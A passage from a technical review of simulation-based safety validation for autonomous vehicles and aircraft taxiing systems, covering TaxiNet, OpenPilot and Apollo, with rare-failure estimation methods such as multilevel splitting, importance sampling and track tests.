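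The effect of clouds was harder to explain. Dark clouds made TaxiNet much worse at 8 am but better at 2 pm. Images taken in clear weather at 2 pm are bright and sharp, but brightness could not be the problem because the network did very well at noon. The team compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter.

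To test this explanation, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day. They ran the series with X-Plane's shadows on, then repeated it with them off, which nobody could do at a real airport. Performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon with shadows on, and the fluctuations disappeared when they were off. This is much better evidence than the plots, because the angle and colour of the sunlight also change with the hour, and switching off the shadows left those changes in place.

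Fremont and colleagues then repeated the failed runs, replacing the network's estimates with the true position and heading from the simulator. Every run passed, so they attributed all the failures to the network. This is a good reason to repair the network first, but it doesn't show that only a better network would help. A controller that averaged several estimates or ignored sudden jumps might have handled some of the same errors.

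Diagnosing failures by eye gets harder as the number of parameters grows. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes a way to sort failures into types automatically. A model that takes both images and text is then used to check for signs of these types while a robot is moving.

### Retraining the network

The simplest repair was to train a new network on images from the same Scenic program, with one image per scene. The new training set had as many images as the original. The team first chose scenes at random, then used a Halton sequence, which spreads its points evenly. For a single parameter between 0 and 1, such a sequence might begin 0.5, 0.25, 0.75, 0.125, 0.625, and each new point falls in a gap.

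Neither network handled the crossing well. For a third network, the team raised the share of scenes between 1,200 and 1,600 metres from 20% to 50%, and the share in the first 400 metres, another weak stretch, from 20% to 35%. They also tried to improve the random-scene network by training it further with 20% more images. The table shows the results.

| Training images | Satisfied the rule | Left the runway |
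|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, more scenes at the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random scenes, then 20% more of the same | 85% | – |
| Random scenes, then 20% from a learned failure distribution | 82% | – |
| Random scenes, then 20% from the crossing | 73% | – |

The new networks perform much better than the original, but the comparison favours them. Their training images came from the same program as the test runs, while the original network was trained on a different set. Some of the gain may come from the similarity between training and test images, and that part would not carry over to another runway.

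Training on evenly spread scenes made little difference to how often the aircraft satisfied the rule. With about 4,000 runs per network, a gap of one percentage point could easily be chance, but the fall in runway departures from 3.9% to 0.6% is too large to be chance. However, the paper reports only one network for each training set, and two networks trained in the same way can differ considerably, as the trained ship adversaries did.

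The specialised network rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it typically strayed several metres from the centreline there, which breaks the rule. It also did worse than the other two new networks along the rest of the runway. The size of the training set was fixed, so every extra image of the crossing replaced an image of somewhere else. Fremont and colleagues suggest that a larger set might help.

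The failure distribution in the table came from VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler, which repeatedly shifts the Scenic program's probabilities towards the scenes that scored worst. After about 1,200 runs, it had raised the probability of starting between 1,400 and 1,600 metres from 10% to 79%, locating the crossing without a map. But the network did no better when the team added images from the learned distribution, and much worse when they added images of the crossing alone. They do not explain why. Perhaps a network trained on images without clear markings learns to rely on other clues, which mislead it elsewhere.

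Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system. They completed only one round of the cycle, so they do not know how much additional rounds would help.

### Failures in the pixels

A network can pass ordinary tests and still be vulnerable to disturbances in its images. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) trained a much smaller network, which takes images shrunk to 128 grey pixels. They simulated 400 runs in four kinds of cloud cover, between 9 am and 3 pm. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline, and never much more than a metre. They then used adaptive stress testing to search for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that would push the aircraft more than 10 metres off the centreline.

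A disturbance to 128 pixels consists of 128 numbers every second, far too many for the search to choose one by one. Julian and colleagues instead chose them using Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks from their weights. Marabou can check whether any disturbance that changes each pixel by at most δ would move the steering command by more than a given amount. By repeating this check with different amounts, they found the disturbance that steers the aircraft furthest to one side. The search then had to choose only a direction and a size each second. This method needs access to the network's weights but still treats the simulator as a black box.

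With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the search found no failure when δ was at most 0.027. At 0.028, it drove the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. At 0.035, steering the aircraft steadily left was not enough to cause a failure, so the search steered it right and then sharply left, and it crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. Julian and colleagues suspected that the gap mattered and replayed the same disturbances from other points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed between dashes and otherwise stayed on the taxiway, a weakness that the 400 ordinary runs had not revealed.

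It is harder to say whether these failures are likely. Julian and colleagues give each disturbance a normal density that depends only on its size, and their published scores are consistent with a standard deviation of 0.01. The failure with disturbances of 0.04, or four standard deviations, takes 11 steps and scores −98. The one with disturbances of 0.028 scores −126 because it takes 26 steps, so the run with larger disturbances counts as more likely. As with ACAS X, this ranking depends on the unit. If disturbances are measured on the pixel scale instead of in standard deviations, the scores become about −47 and −6, and the order reverses.

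The bigger problem is that the worst possible pattern gets the same likelihood as any other pattern of the same size. The team also replaced Marabou with random sampling, drawing 5,000 patterns at each step and keeping the one that changed the steering most. At a δ of 0.035, the aircraft never went more than 5 metres from the centreline. Ordinary camera noise is therefore very unlikely to produce the failures that Marabou found, although those failures do show where the network is weak. Noise can still make the steering less accurate. *SAVER* (2024) found that, with random noise on every pixel, a simulated aircraft starting 5 metres from the centreline had less than a 90% chance of being within 1 metre of it after taxiing 100 metres.

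Fremont and colleagues prefer to vary weather, light and position because the resulting failures could easily occur in reality. But someone has to name each parameter first, and nobody had thought to include the position of the gaps between dashes.

### Working backwards from the edge

A tester may also want to know every starting position from which the aircraft will leave the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, calculate this by working backwards from the runway's edge. In simplified form, the method gives each state *s* a value, which is the smallest margin to the edge on the run that starts there:

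$$V(s) = \min\{\,\ell(s),\; V(s')\,\}$$

Here *ℓ*(*s*) is the current margin, 10 metres minus the distance from the centreline, and *s*′ is the state the controller steers the aircraft into next. An aircraft 6 metres from the centreline has a margin of 4 metres. If the next state has a value of −1, the aircraft will leave the runway, so the current state's value is also −1. The program starts with the margins and applies the formula repeatedly, and each pass covers one more future step. The states with values of zero or less make up the failing region.

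This is efficient because, for a fixed time of day, the image depends only on the aircraft's position and heading. The program renders one image for each point on a grid of about a million states, records the steering command and reuses it for every run that passes through that point. The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, whereas Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every grid point would have taken 67.5 days.

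That comparison matters only to someone who wants the full map. Random runs produced one unusual failure about once in every 145 tries, which takes only about 15 minutes of computing at six seconds a run. The map makes such a failure easier to recognise, because an engineer can see an odd bulge in the failing region and look there. It can still miss failures between grid points, which are 22 centimetres apart across the runway and 1.5 metres apart along it.

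Chakraborty and Bansal traced the bulge to a marking at the side of the runway. The network misidentified it as the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When they covered the marking with a patch the colour of the tarmac, the aircraft taxied successfully. It also succeeded at night, when the marking was too dark to see. From other starting points it failed only at night, because the network could not detect the real centreline.

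Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, extended the analysis to five runways, three times of day and two kinds of cloud cover. They found that the aircraft's evening shadow hardly affected their network. Shadows had clearly misled the network in Fremont and colleagues' experiment, so a diagnosis for one version of TaxiNet may not hold for another.

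They also confirmed that the size of a network's errors is a poor predictor of failure. From some states, the network's estimate was very inaccurate but the aircraft recovered, while from others a small error grew until the aircraft left the runway.

Their retraining, like that of Fremont and colleagues, had mixed results. They added failure images from one runway, taken on clear mornings and nights, to the original training set. The failing region shrank by 20%. On a second runway, however, the new network did worse than the old one from some starting positions. It also failed where another runway merged from the right, which the added images had not shown.

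### Conditions that nobody varied

Fremont and colleagues found the crossing because it lay within the 2,000 metres they had chosen to test. Their Scenic program simulated only the hours from 6 am to 6 pm, so it could not have found a failure at 9 pm. It also left out other aircraft, snow, worn paint and a dirty lens.

The tests also include no light rain. X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%, so Julian and colleagues started the range there. They suggest that a real aircraft on a taxiway could be used to check X-Plane's accuracy, but they did not do this themselves.

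Mathematical proof does not remove this limit, because it needs a formula that produces the images. The formula in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) is a neural network trained to generate a runway image from the aircraft's position. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) built a smaller and more accurate image generator and tested it on taxiing and emergency braking. They acknowledge that any guarantee applies to the generator, which was trained on simulated images, and that nothing formally connects the generator to a real camera.

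*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates the probability that the aircraft will leave the taxiway without generating images. It replaces the camera and the network with a table of error rates measured on 11,108 images. The calculation assumes that these images are representative and that conditions do not change. It also draws a new error at each step, with odds that depend only on the aircraft's state. A shadow that causes errors for twenty seconds would therefore count as a series of unrelated mistakes, which makes long runs of errors look much rarer than they are.

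Another approach is to detect unfamiliar conditions while the aircraft is moving. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that check the operating conditions, those that compare the input with the training data, and those that look for odd behaviour in the network itself. Chakraborty and colleagues monitored for failure directly, by training a second network to recognise images from the failing region, using three runways in the morning and at night. They slowed the aircraft slightly each time this network flagged an image, which reduced the failing region from 25.75% of states to 14.83%.

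They then tested the monitor on evening images from all five runways. It caught 99.2% of the failure images on average, but on one of the two new runways it classified only about 70% of all images correctly. Almost all its mistakes there were false alarms, which would slow or stop an aircraft that was in no danger. It also had trouble with failures caused by yellow lines on a test runway, because none of the runways in its training data had yellow lines.

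## A driver-assistance system on a simulated highway: estimating the failure rate

The failure rates measured for TaxiNet apply only to the test runs. To estimate how often a machine fails in use, a tester needs a disturbance model that resembles real operation, and usually very many runs. In 2019, Norden and colleagues, of the company Trustworthy AI, tried to estimate this rate for OpenPilot, Comma AI's open-source driver-assistance system for highways. They describe their test as the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial system of this kind.

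OpenPilot was then running on more than 4,500 cars and had covered over 10 million miles. It steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. Two neural networks process images from a dashboard camera, one to estimate the camera's motion and the other to detect vehicles. A conventional planner uses their estimates to choose a path by model predictive control, so only the system's perception is learned.

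The software had never run in a simulator, so the team wrote a fake camera driver that passed simulated images to the networks. They also forced components that normally run in parallel to run in a fixed order, so that they could repeat a run. They then treated the system as a black box that returned one number per run.

### Six vehicles and 426 numbers

Each run lasts up to ten seconds and takes place in CARLA, on about a kilometre of highway with a right-hand bend between two straight sections. OpenPilot drives one of six vehicles, and 426 random numbers determine everything else.

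| What varies | Numbers | How the testers drew them |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 4 | Sun at any height from the horizon to overhead; thin or thick cloud with equal probability; rain under the thickest cloud; water on the road, regardless of rain |
| Position and speed of the six vehicles | 18 | Along a 500-metre stretch, within 25 centimetres of the lane's centre, at 15 to 25 metres per second |
| Behaviour of the other drivers | 404 | Weights in the last layer of a neural network that imitates human drivers |

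The driver network came from earlier research that had checked it against recordings of American highway traffic. For each run, the program draws a new set of weights for the network's last layer, which produces a slightly different driving style. The same weights control all five cars, so the model can't easily represent one reckless driver among four careful ones.

The score of a run is its smallest time to collision:

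$$f(x) = \min_t \, \min_i \, T_i(t)$$

*T*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) is the time until OpenPilot's car would touch vehicle *i* if both kept their current velocities. If OpenPilot is 20 metres behind a car and closing at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds. A run fails if the score drops below 0.1 seconds. At the same closing speed, that is a gap of half a metre, so some failures are very near misses rather than crashes.

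### The cost of plain sampling

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability *p* is to draw *N* runs from the disturbance model and count the failures. The typical error, as a fraction of *p*, is

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx \frac{1-p}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

For a failure probability of one in a million and an error of 10%, this gives 100 million runs of ten seconds each, or almost 32 years of simulated driving. The error depends on the number of failures in the sample, and getting it down to 10% takes about 100 failures, however many runs that requires.

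If *N* independent runs produce no failures, the failure probability is below roughly 3/*N* with 95% confidence, so 300 clean runs put it below 1%. Showing that failures are very rare therefore takes many runs. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) cites a rate of 1.26 fatal accidents per 100 million miles of driving. To show that an automated car does better, a tester would need about 240 million miles without a fatal accident.

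Arief and colleagues also warn that rare failures lead to underestimates that are extremely hard to detect. If the true failure probability is one in 10,000, a test of 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no failures. The tester would then estimate the risk at zero and could not tell from the data that the estimate was wrong.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Adaptive multilevel splitting can measure a failure probability as well as collect different kinds of failure. It replaces one rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. If a tenth of all runs have a time to collision below some limit, and a tenth of those fall below a stricter limit, then one run in a hundred meets the stricter limit. In general,

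$$P(f < \gamma) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(f < L_k \mid f < L_{k-1})$$

where the limits *L*<sub>k</sub> fall from infinity to the failure threshold γ. The program chooses them as it goes along:

1. Draw *N* runs from the disturbance model, simulate them, and set the running estimate of the probability to 1.
2. Sort the runs by time to collision.
3. Set the next limit so that a fixed fraction of the runs falls below it, but never set it lower than γ.
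4. Multiply the running estimate by the fraction of runs below the limit. If the limit has reached γ, stop and report the estimate.
5. Discard the runs above the limit and replace each with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.
6. Move every copy several steps by a random walk through the space of disturbances, then go back to step 2.

In the last step, the copies must remain typical of the runs that the disturbance model produces below the limit. In a standard version, the program changes a copy's numbers slightly and simulates the result. It rejects the change if the time to collision rises above the limit. Otherwise, it always accepts the change if the new run is at least as probable as the old one, and accepts it half the time if the new run is half as probable. Without the rule about probability, the copies would drift towards bizarre traffic and the estimate would be wrong.

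Take a failure probability of one in a million, with 1,000 runs at each level. The program keeps the most dangerous tenth, so it needs six levels (0.1<sup>6</sup> is one in a million). The first level takes 1,000 simulations. Each of the other five replaces 900 runs and moves each replacement ten steps, which takes 9,000 more, so the total is 46,000. If all the runs at a level were independent, the relative error would be

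$$\sqrt{6 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1 \times 1000}} \approx 0.23$$

Plain sampling needs about 18.5 million runs for the same accuracy, some 400 times as many as splitting. The advantage of splitting grows as failures become rarer, because a failure that is ten times rarer adds only one level here but requires ten times as many runs with plain sampling. With the same settings, splitting would ideally need about a tenth as many runs as plain sampling for a failure probability of one in 10,000, but plain sampling would need fewer runs for a probability of one in 100.

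The probability of reaching each level from the previous one should be about the same, as *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) explains. Splitting a probability of 0.01 into 0.1 × 0.1 gives a relative variance of (9 + 9)/*N*, while splitting it into 0.5 × 0.02 gives (1 + 49)/*N*, nearly three times as much.

The 23% error is a best case. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that the estimate is right on average if every replacement is a fresh, exact draw from the region below the limit. A random walk only approximates such draws. Ten copies of one survivor may still be similar after ten small steps, so 1,000 runs may contain less information than 1,000 independent ones would.

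Engineers also call the method subset simulation. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test automated driving, said they already use similar techniques. They named the large number of variables in a driving scenario as the main limitation.

### Drawing failures on purpose

When Norden and colleagues gave splitting and plain sampling the same number of OpenPilot runs, splitting reduced the variance by at most a factor of ten, about what the ideal calculation gives for an event this rare. For events more common than one in 1,000, plain sampling was more accurate. The hundredfold saving they report came from adding importance sampling.

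Importance sampling draws runs from a different distribution *q*, the proposal, and gives each failure a weight to correct for this:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

In the braking example from the beginning, the car failed when the vehicle ahead braked hard in clear weather (probability 0.009) or in fog (0.001). Suppose the tester simulates all four cases equally often, 25 times each. Every clear-weather failure then has a weight of 0.009/0.25 = 0.036, and every failure in fog has a weight of 0.001/0.25 = 0.004. The estimate is

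$$\frac{25 \times 0.036 + 25 \times 0.004}{100} = 0.01$$

which is the correct answer, from a sample in which half the runs failed instead of one in a hundred.

The best proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Here it would draw clear weather 90% of the time and fog 10%, and every weight would be exactly 0.01. Renganathan and Booth (2026) point out in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* that one run from this proposal would give the exact failure probability, but that nobody can construct it without already knowing that probability.

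A poor proposal can give worse estimates than plain sampling. Suppose the tester simulates hard braking in clear weather half the time but fog only once in 100,000 runs. About 99% of 1,000-run tests would include no fog and give an estimated failure probability of about 0.009. Almost all the others would include one fog run, with a weight of 100, and give an estimate of about 0.109. The method is still right on average, but hardly any single test gives the right answer.

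For their proposal, Norden and colleagues used the normalizing flow that they had trained on the failures found by splitting. This generative model can also calculate the density *q*(*x*) of each sample. It generated about a thousand times as many failures as plain sampling, and its estimates had about a hundredth of the variance. The comparison was fair in one important way, because they gave plain sampling extra runs to match those used by splitting. But if splitting missed a kind of failure, the flow had no examples of it to learn from. It would probably draw that kind very rarely, like the fog in the example, and the small variance would be misleading.

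Arief and colleagues build the proposal differently. They train a neural network to separate dangerous cases from safe ones, find the most likely points in each part of the dangerous region, and draw new cases from around those points. They report that this took 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling to reach an error of 10%, and over 600 times fewer for a traffic-sign classifier. Their method assumes a Gaussian disturbance model and needs some dangerous cases to learn from.

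### One failure in 1,250 miles

OpenPilot failed in roughly one run in 10,000. Each run covered 200 metres (ten seconds at an average speed of 20 metres per second), so 10,000 runs cover 2,000 kilometres. Norden and colleagues report the rate as one failure per 1,250 miles.

They checked this figure against about 160,000 plain runs, which at that rate would contain only about 16 failures, so chance alone leaves a range from about one failure in 800 miles to one in 2,200. The conversion into miles is also approximate, because each mile consists of eight separate runs that begin with six vehicles placed at random on the same stretch of road. The runs never include long empty roads or failures that take more than ten seconds to develop.

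The failures fell into four groups, depending on whether there was sun or rain and whether the vehicles were travelling at similar or very different speeds. In direct sunlight, OpenPilot failed to detect a blue car ahead and rear-ended it. In heavy rain, it misjudged the edges of its lane. The collisions were glancing at similar speeds and violent at very different speeds. A typical failure in rain was about twice as likely under the disturbance model as a typical failure in sunlight.

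OpenPilot's own debugging display showed that the planner contributed to failures that at first seemed to come from the vision networks. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception system correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead. Its best estimate had also shifted well forward. The planner made a plan that was safe for a car at the estimated position, but it didn't allow for the uncertainty and accelerated into the real car. Neither part had failed badly on its own. Norden and colleagues conclude that testing the parts separately can't reveal this kind of failure, and they recommend a more cautious planner as well as better vision.

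The figure is not a crash rate for cars on the road. CARLA had no radar model at the time, but most cars with OpenPilot had a radar that might have prevented some of the collisions. The simulated car also had no driver to take over. It failed about once every 1,250 miles, or about 28 hours at 20 metres per second, whereas Comma AI claimed in 2018 that real drivers took over about once an hour. Presumably some of those interventions prevented accidents.

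The result also concerns software from 2019. *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems* (2022) tested OpenPilot in CARLA with simulated radar to find the starting gaps and speeds from which it can safely follow a car moving at constant speed. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) tested OpenPilot with lighting and road-surface effects that mislead its lane detection. Nobody seems to have published a newer estimate of its failure rate per mile.

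Newer evidence suggests that rare-failure searches work on other commercial systems. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a self-driving truck's software with adaptive stress testing and with a diffusion model, a type of generative network, trained to produce varied failures. Both methods found simulated collisions when vehicles merged or cut in, where plain sampling had found none. The researchers then sorted the failures into types and identified the moments in each run that contributed most to the collision.

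### When a run only passes or fails

Splitting requires a score that shows how close a safe run came to failure. Some tests provide only a pass or a fail, and the simulator may be too slow for tens of thousands of runs. Moss and colleagues designed Bayesian safety validation for these cases. They tested it on a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. A failure is an image in which the network misses the runway. X-Plane generated the images, which varied only in the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway.

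The program's fast approximation of the simulator, called a surrogate model, predicts the probability of failure at every combination of angle and distance, and how uncertain that prediction is. In each round the program simulates three new images. One comes from where the surrogate is least certain, one from the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one from the predicted failing region, with likely conditions favoured throughout. It then refits the surrogate. After the last round, the program evaluates the surrogate on a fine grid and adds up the probability of the points that it predicts will fail:

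$$P_{\text{fail}} \approx \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\hat g(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)}$$

Here *ĝ* is 1 where the surrogate predicts a failure and 0 elsewhere. With 250,000 grid points this takes no further simulation.

The program found 571 failures in 999 runs, whereas plain sampling would have found about six. It estimated the failure probability at 0.0058, and the estimate settled after just over 400 runs. On three artificial problems with known answers, the program's error was below 1%.

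The runway estimate has no such check. A check by plain sampling would have needed about 17,000 images to measure a probability of 0.0058 to within 10%, which seems feasible for a single validation, but the paper does not report one. The runway problem also suits the method unusually well because it has only two variables, whereas a grid over OpenPilot's 426 would be impossible. The test is not closed loop, and an aircraft that fails to detect the runway in one image may well detect it in the next, so 0.0058 is not the probability of a bad landing. Moss and colleagues say the work supplements the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft by the US Federal Aviation Administration, alongside the usual procedures for aviation software.

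Renganathan and Booth try to reduce the number of runs further by using the same simulations to fit the surrogate and to calculate the final estimate. They aim for hundreds of runs where earlier methods often took thousands, but their method requires a numerical score.

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn a score from examples already labelled as failures or successes, which removes the need to design one by hand. A neural network represents each example as a point, with the failures close together, and the score used in subset simulation is the distance from a new case to the failures. They tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits, by slightly altering images and counting the mistakes. The true probability of a mistake was about 0.0040. Subset simulation with a conventional score gave an estimate of 0.0096, and the learned score reduced the average error by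 a factor of 400 to 500.

This result is less impressive than it looks. An event with a probability of 0.004 is not very rare, and plain sampling could estimate that probability to within 10% with about 25,000 samples. The learned score used over 660,000 queries, more than the conventional score. The method also needs labelled failures at the start, which testers of a mature system lack. Wang and colleagues have not tried it on a physical controller.

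### Disturbances at every step

In the OpenPilot test, the program draws all 426 numbers before the run begins. Sensor noise or gusts of wind change throughout a run, and a proposal for the whole sequence would have to cover thousands of numbers at once. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a neural network that reads the current state and proposes only the next disturbance. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios at each step:

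$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the network makes each of ten gusts twice as likely as in reality, a failure in that run counts as 1/1,024 of a failure.

They compared this with plain sampling on four simulated systems, with 50,000 runs per trial and ten trials for each method. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the reference probability.

| System under test | Failure probability | Steps per run | Plain sampling | State-dependent proposal |
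|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pendulum | 1 in 51,000 | 20 | 81% | 6% |
| Car approaching a crosswalk | 1 in 17,000 | 100 | 28% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1 in 45,000 | 40 | 54% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 1 in 15,000 | 200 | 74% | 9% |

Each reference value came from ten million plain runs. For the pendulum, that means about 200 failures and an uncertainty of 7%, so the new method was about as accurate as the reference value used to judge it.

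The cross-entropy method, also included in the comparison, produced a dangerous underestimate. The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, but this method learned to push it only one way, so its estimates were about half the true probability. The estimates also varied little between trials, so repeating the experiment would have falsely reassured a tester.

None of the four systems relies on a large neural network. The collision avoidance system, for example, received the other aircraft's exact position instead of a camera image. The method also must read the simulator's state and set a disturbance at every step, whereas the OpenPilot test required only a score at the end.

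### If the disturbance model is wrong

All these methods reduce the error from having too few runs, but none reduces the error from a disturbance model that misrepresents the world. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that no search algorithm can correct for unrealistic traffic or images.

The weather settings show how large this error could be. Half of the runs have thick cloud, and it rains in about 84% of those, so it rains in about 42% of all runs. The rain is always heavy, with an intensity of at least 70 on CARLA's scale of 0 to 100. Hardly any highway has weather like this. If all of OpenPilot's failures occurred in rain, and such rain really falls during 4.2% of driving, then with the same car, simulator and search, the failure probability would be one in 100,000 runs instead of one in 10,000. The headline figure would be one failure in 12,500 miles.

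But OpenPilot also failed in sunlight. If half of the failures occurred in dry weather, the same correction would change the estimate only from one in 1,250 miles to about one in 1,400, because making rainy runs rarer also makes dry runs more common. An engineer who knows the conditions of each failure can make this correction without new simulations, by multiplying each failure's weight by the real frequency of its conditions and dividing by their frequency in the model.

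Errors in the model of other drivers' behaviour are harder to correct, because failures often depend on extreme behaviour, which recordings of ordinary traffic rarely contain. Suppose the car fails only when the vehicle ahead brakes at least four standard deviations harder than average. Under a Gaussian model, the probability is about one in 32,000. The standard deviation is hard to measure, however, and if it is really 17% larger than the engineers estimated from their recordings, the same braking is only 3.4 standard deviations from the average and the probability is about one in 3,200, ten times higher.

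Moss and colleagues likewise stress that their estimate depends largely on the chosen distributions of approach angle and distance, and they suggest learning these from flight data.

Norden and colleagues argue that the search still finds dangerous situations efficiently when the disturbance model is wrong. This is probably true, and it makes the method useful for finding faults even if nobody trusts the estimated failure rate. They also want developers to run such tests on every new version of the software. Comparing the rates of two versions can mislead, as an absolute rate can, even though both versions face the same simulated weather. If most failures in the model occur in rain, an update that halves those failures and doubles the ones in sunlight could look like an improvement in the simulator but make the car more dangerous on real roads, where the weather is usually dry.

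## Automated cars on a simulator and a test track: whether failures carry over

The OpenPilot estimate was uncertain because the simulated weather was unlike real weather. A simulator can also misrepresent the car itself, for example its brakes, its sensors or the delays in its software. Such errors can cause false alarms, which are failures that happen only in the simulator and waste engineers' time. They can also lead testers to miss failures that happen only in the real car and may injure someone. To measure either problem, testers have to run the same test in the simulator and with the real car.

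*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a self-driving car's failures in simulation carried over to a test track with a pedestrian dummy. Fremont also led the TaxiNet study, which used the same tools, the Scenic language and the VerifAI toolkit.

### A pedestrian who hesitates

The car was a 2018 Lincoln MKZ Hybrid with a laser scanner, three cameras and satellite positioning accurate to about 2 centimetres. It ran version 3.5 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Neural networks in Apollo find obstacles in the laser data, and other parts of the software predict how the obstacles will move and plan the car's path.

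The simulator was LGSVL, an open-source program from LG Electronics that runs the complete driving software. The team drove around part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, collecting laser scans and photographs. They turned these into a 3D copy of the site, including the bumps in the road.

In the test, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses at 1 metre per second, stops partway, then walks on. The timing and distance vary between runs. The pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car starts moving, walks 4 to 7 metres before stopping, and pauses for 1 to 3 seconds. The Scenic program drew each value uniformly at random from its range, so the test does not model how real pedestrians behave.

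A run failed if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, so its robustness is the smallest distance between the centres minus 2.5 metres.

Some violations are near collisions and others are fairly harmless, because the car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side is only 0.95 metres from it. When the pedestrian's centre is exactly 2.5 metres from the car's centre, it is 40 centimetres from the bumper if the pedestrian is in front of the car, but 1.55 metres from the door if the pedestrian is beside it.

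VerifAI ran 1,294 simulated tests, and about 2% broke the rule. The team plotted the robustness of every test against the three timings and chose seven tests for the track. Two had failed in simulation (F1 and F2). Two had passed, as had tests with similar timings (S1 and S2). The other three were marginal, meaning that they had passed but tests with similar timings had failed (M1 to M3). The plots also showed a second group of failures, in which the pedestrian starts late. The team left these out because they were harder to reproduce with the track equipment.

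### Twenty-three runs on the track

At GoMentum, a motor pulled the dummy across the road on a low platform. The platform could not start automatically after a set delay, so somebody started it by hand when a countdown ended. Eight people needed half a day to set up the test and another half day to do around 25 runs. At that rate, all 1,294 tests would have taken more than five weeks.

| Test | Smallest distance in simulation | Runs on the track | Runs that broke the rule | Smallest distance on the track |
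|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2 | 2.06 to 6.19 m |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 3 | 1.58 to 3.24 m |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 0 | 7.20 to 7.89 m |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 0 | 3.40 to 14.38 m |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1 | 1.94 to 6.36 m |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 0 | 2.79 to 8.50 m |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 0 | 6.36 to 9.00 m |

Of the eight runs of tests that had failed in simulation, five (62.5%) broke the rule on the track, and in one of these the car hit the dummy. Of the fifteen runs of tests that had passed in simulation, fourteen (93.3%) also passed on the track. If the simulation results were unrelated to the track results, a split this uneven would occur about one time in a hundred, so the simulator was useful for choosing tests. The percentages are rough, however. With only eight runs, the true share of simulated failures that carry over could be anywhere from a quarter to nine tenths, and those runs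 cover only two sets of timings.

The 93.3% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because passes are so much more common than failures. About 1,268 of the simulated tests passed. If one in fifteen of them would fail on the track, the simulator missed about 85 failures, compared with about 16 real failures among the 26 it found. The true number missed is probably lower, since the team deliberately picked three of the five passing tests close to failures, and all five runs of S1 and S2 passed. But even if only 2% of the passing tests would fail on the track, that would be about 25 missed failures, still more than the 16 found.

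The one missed failure was in M3, where the simulated car had stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian. That was further than in S1, which the team considered robustly safe. M3's robustness score therefore didn't indicate the risk, but the failures at similar timings did. This is only one case, but it suggests that testers should check the results of tests with similar timings as well as a test's own score.

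### Why the track and the simulator differed

Fremont and colleagues list several possible causes. The car may have started from a slightly different place because of positioning errors, and the person with the countdown may have released the dummy early or late. The simulator simplifies the physics and produces sparser laser data than the real scanner. Apollo also ran on different computers in the two settings, which changes its timing.

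To remove the errors in the dummy's timing, the team re-simulated four track runs five times each, using the timings recorded on the track. The simulated and real paths looked similar but did not match. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. Apollo also would not drive from the real car's starting position, so the team moved the simulated car slightly.

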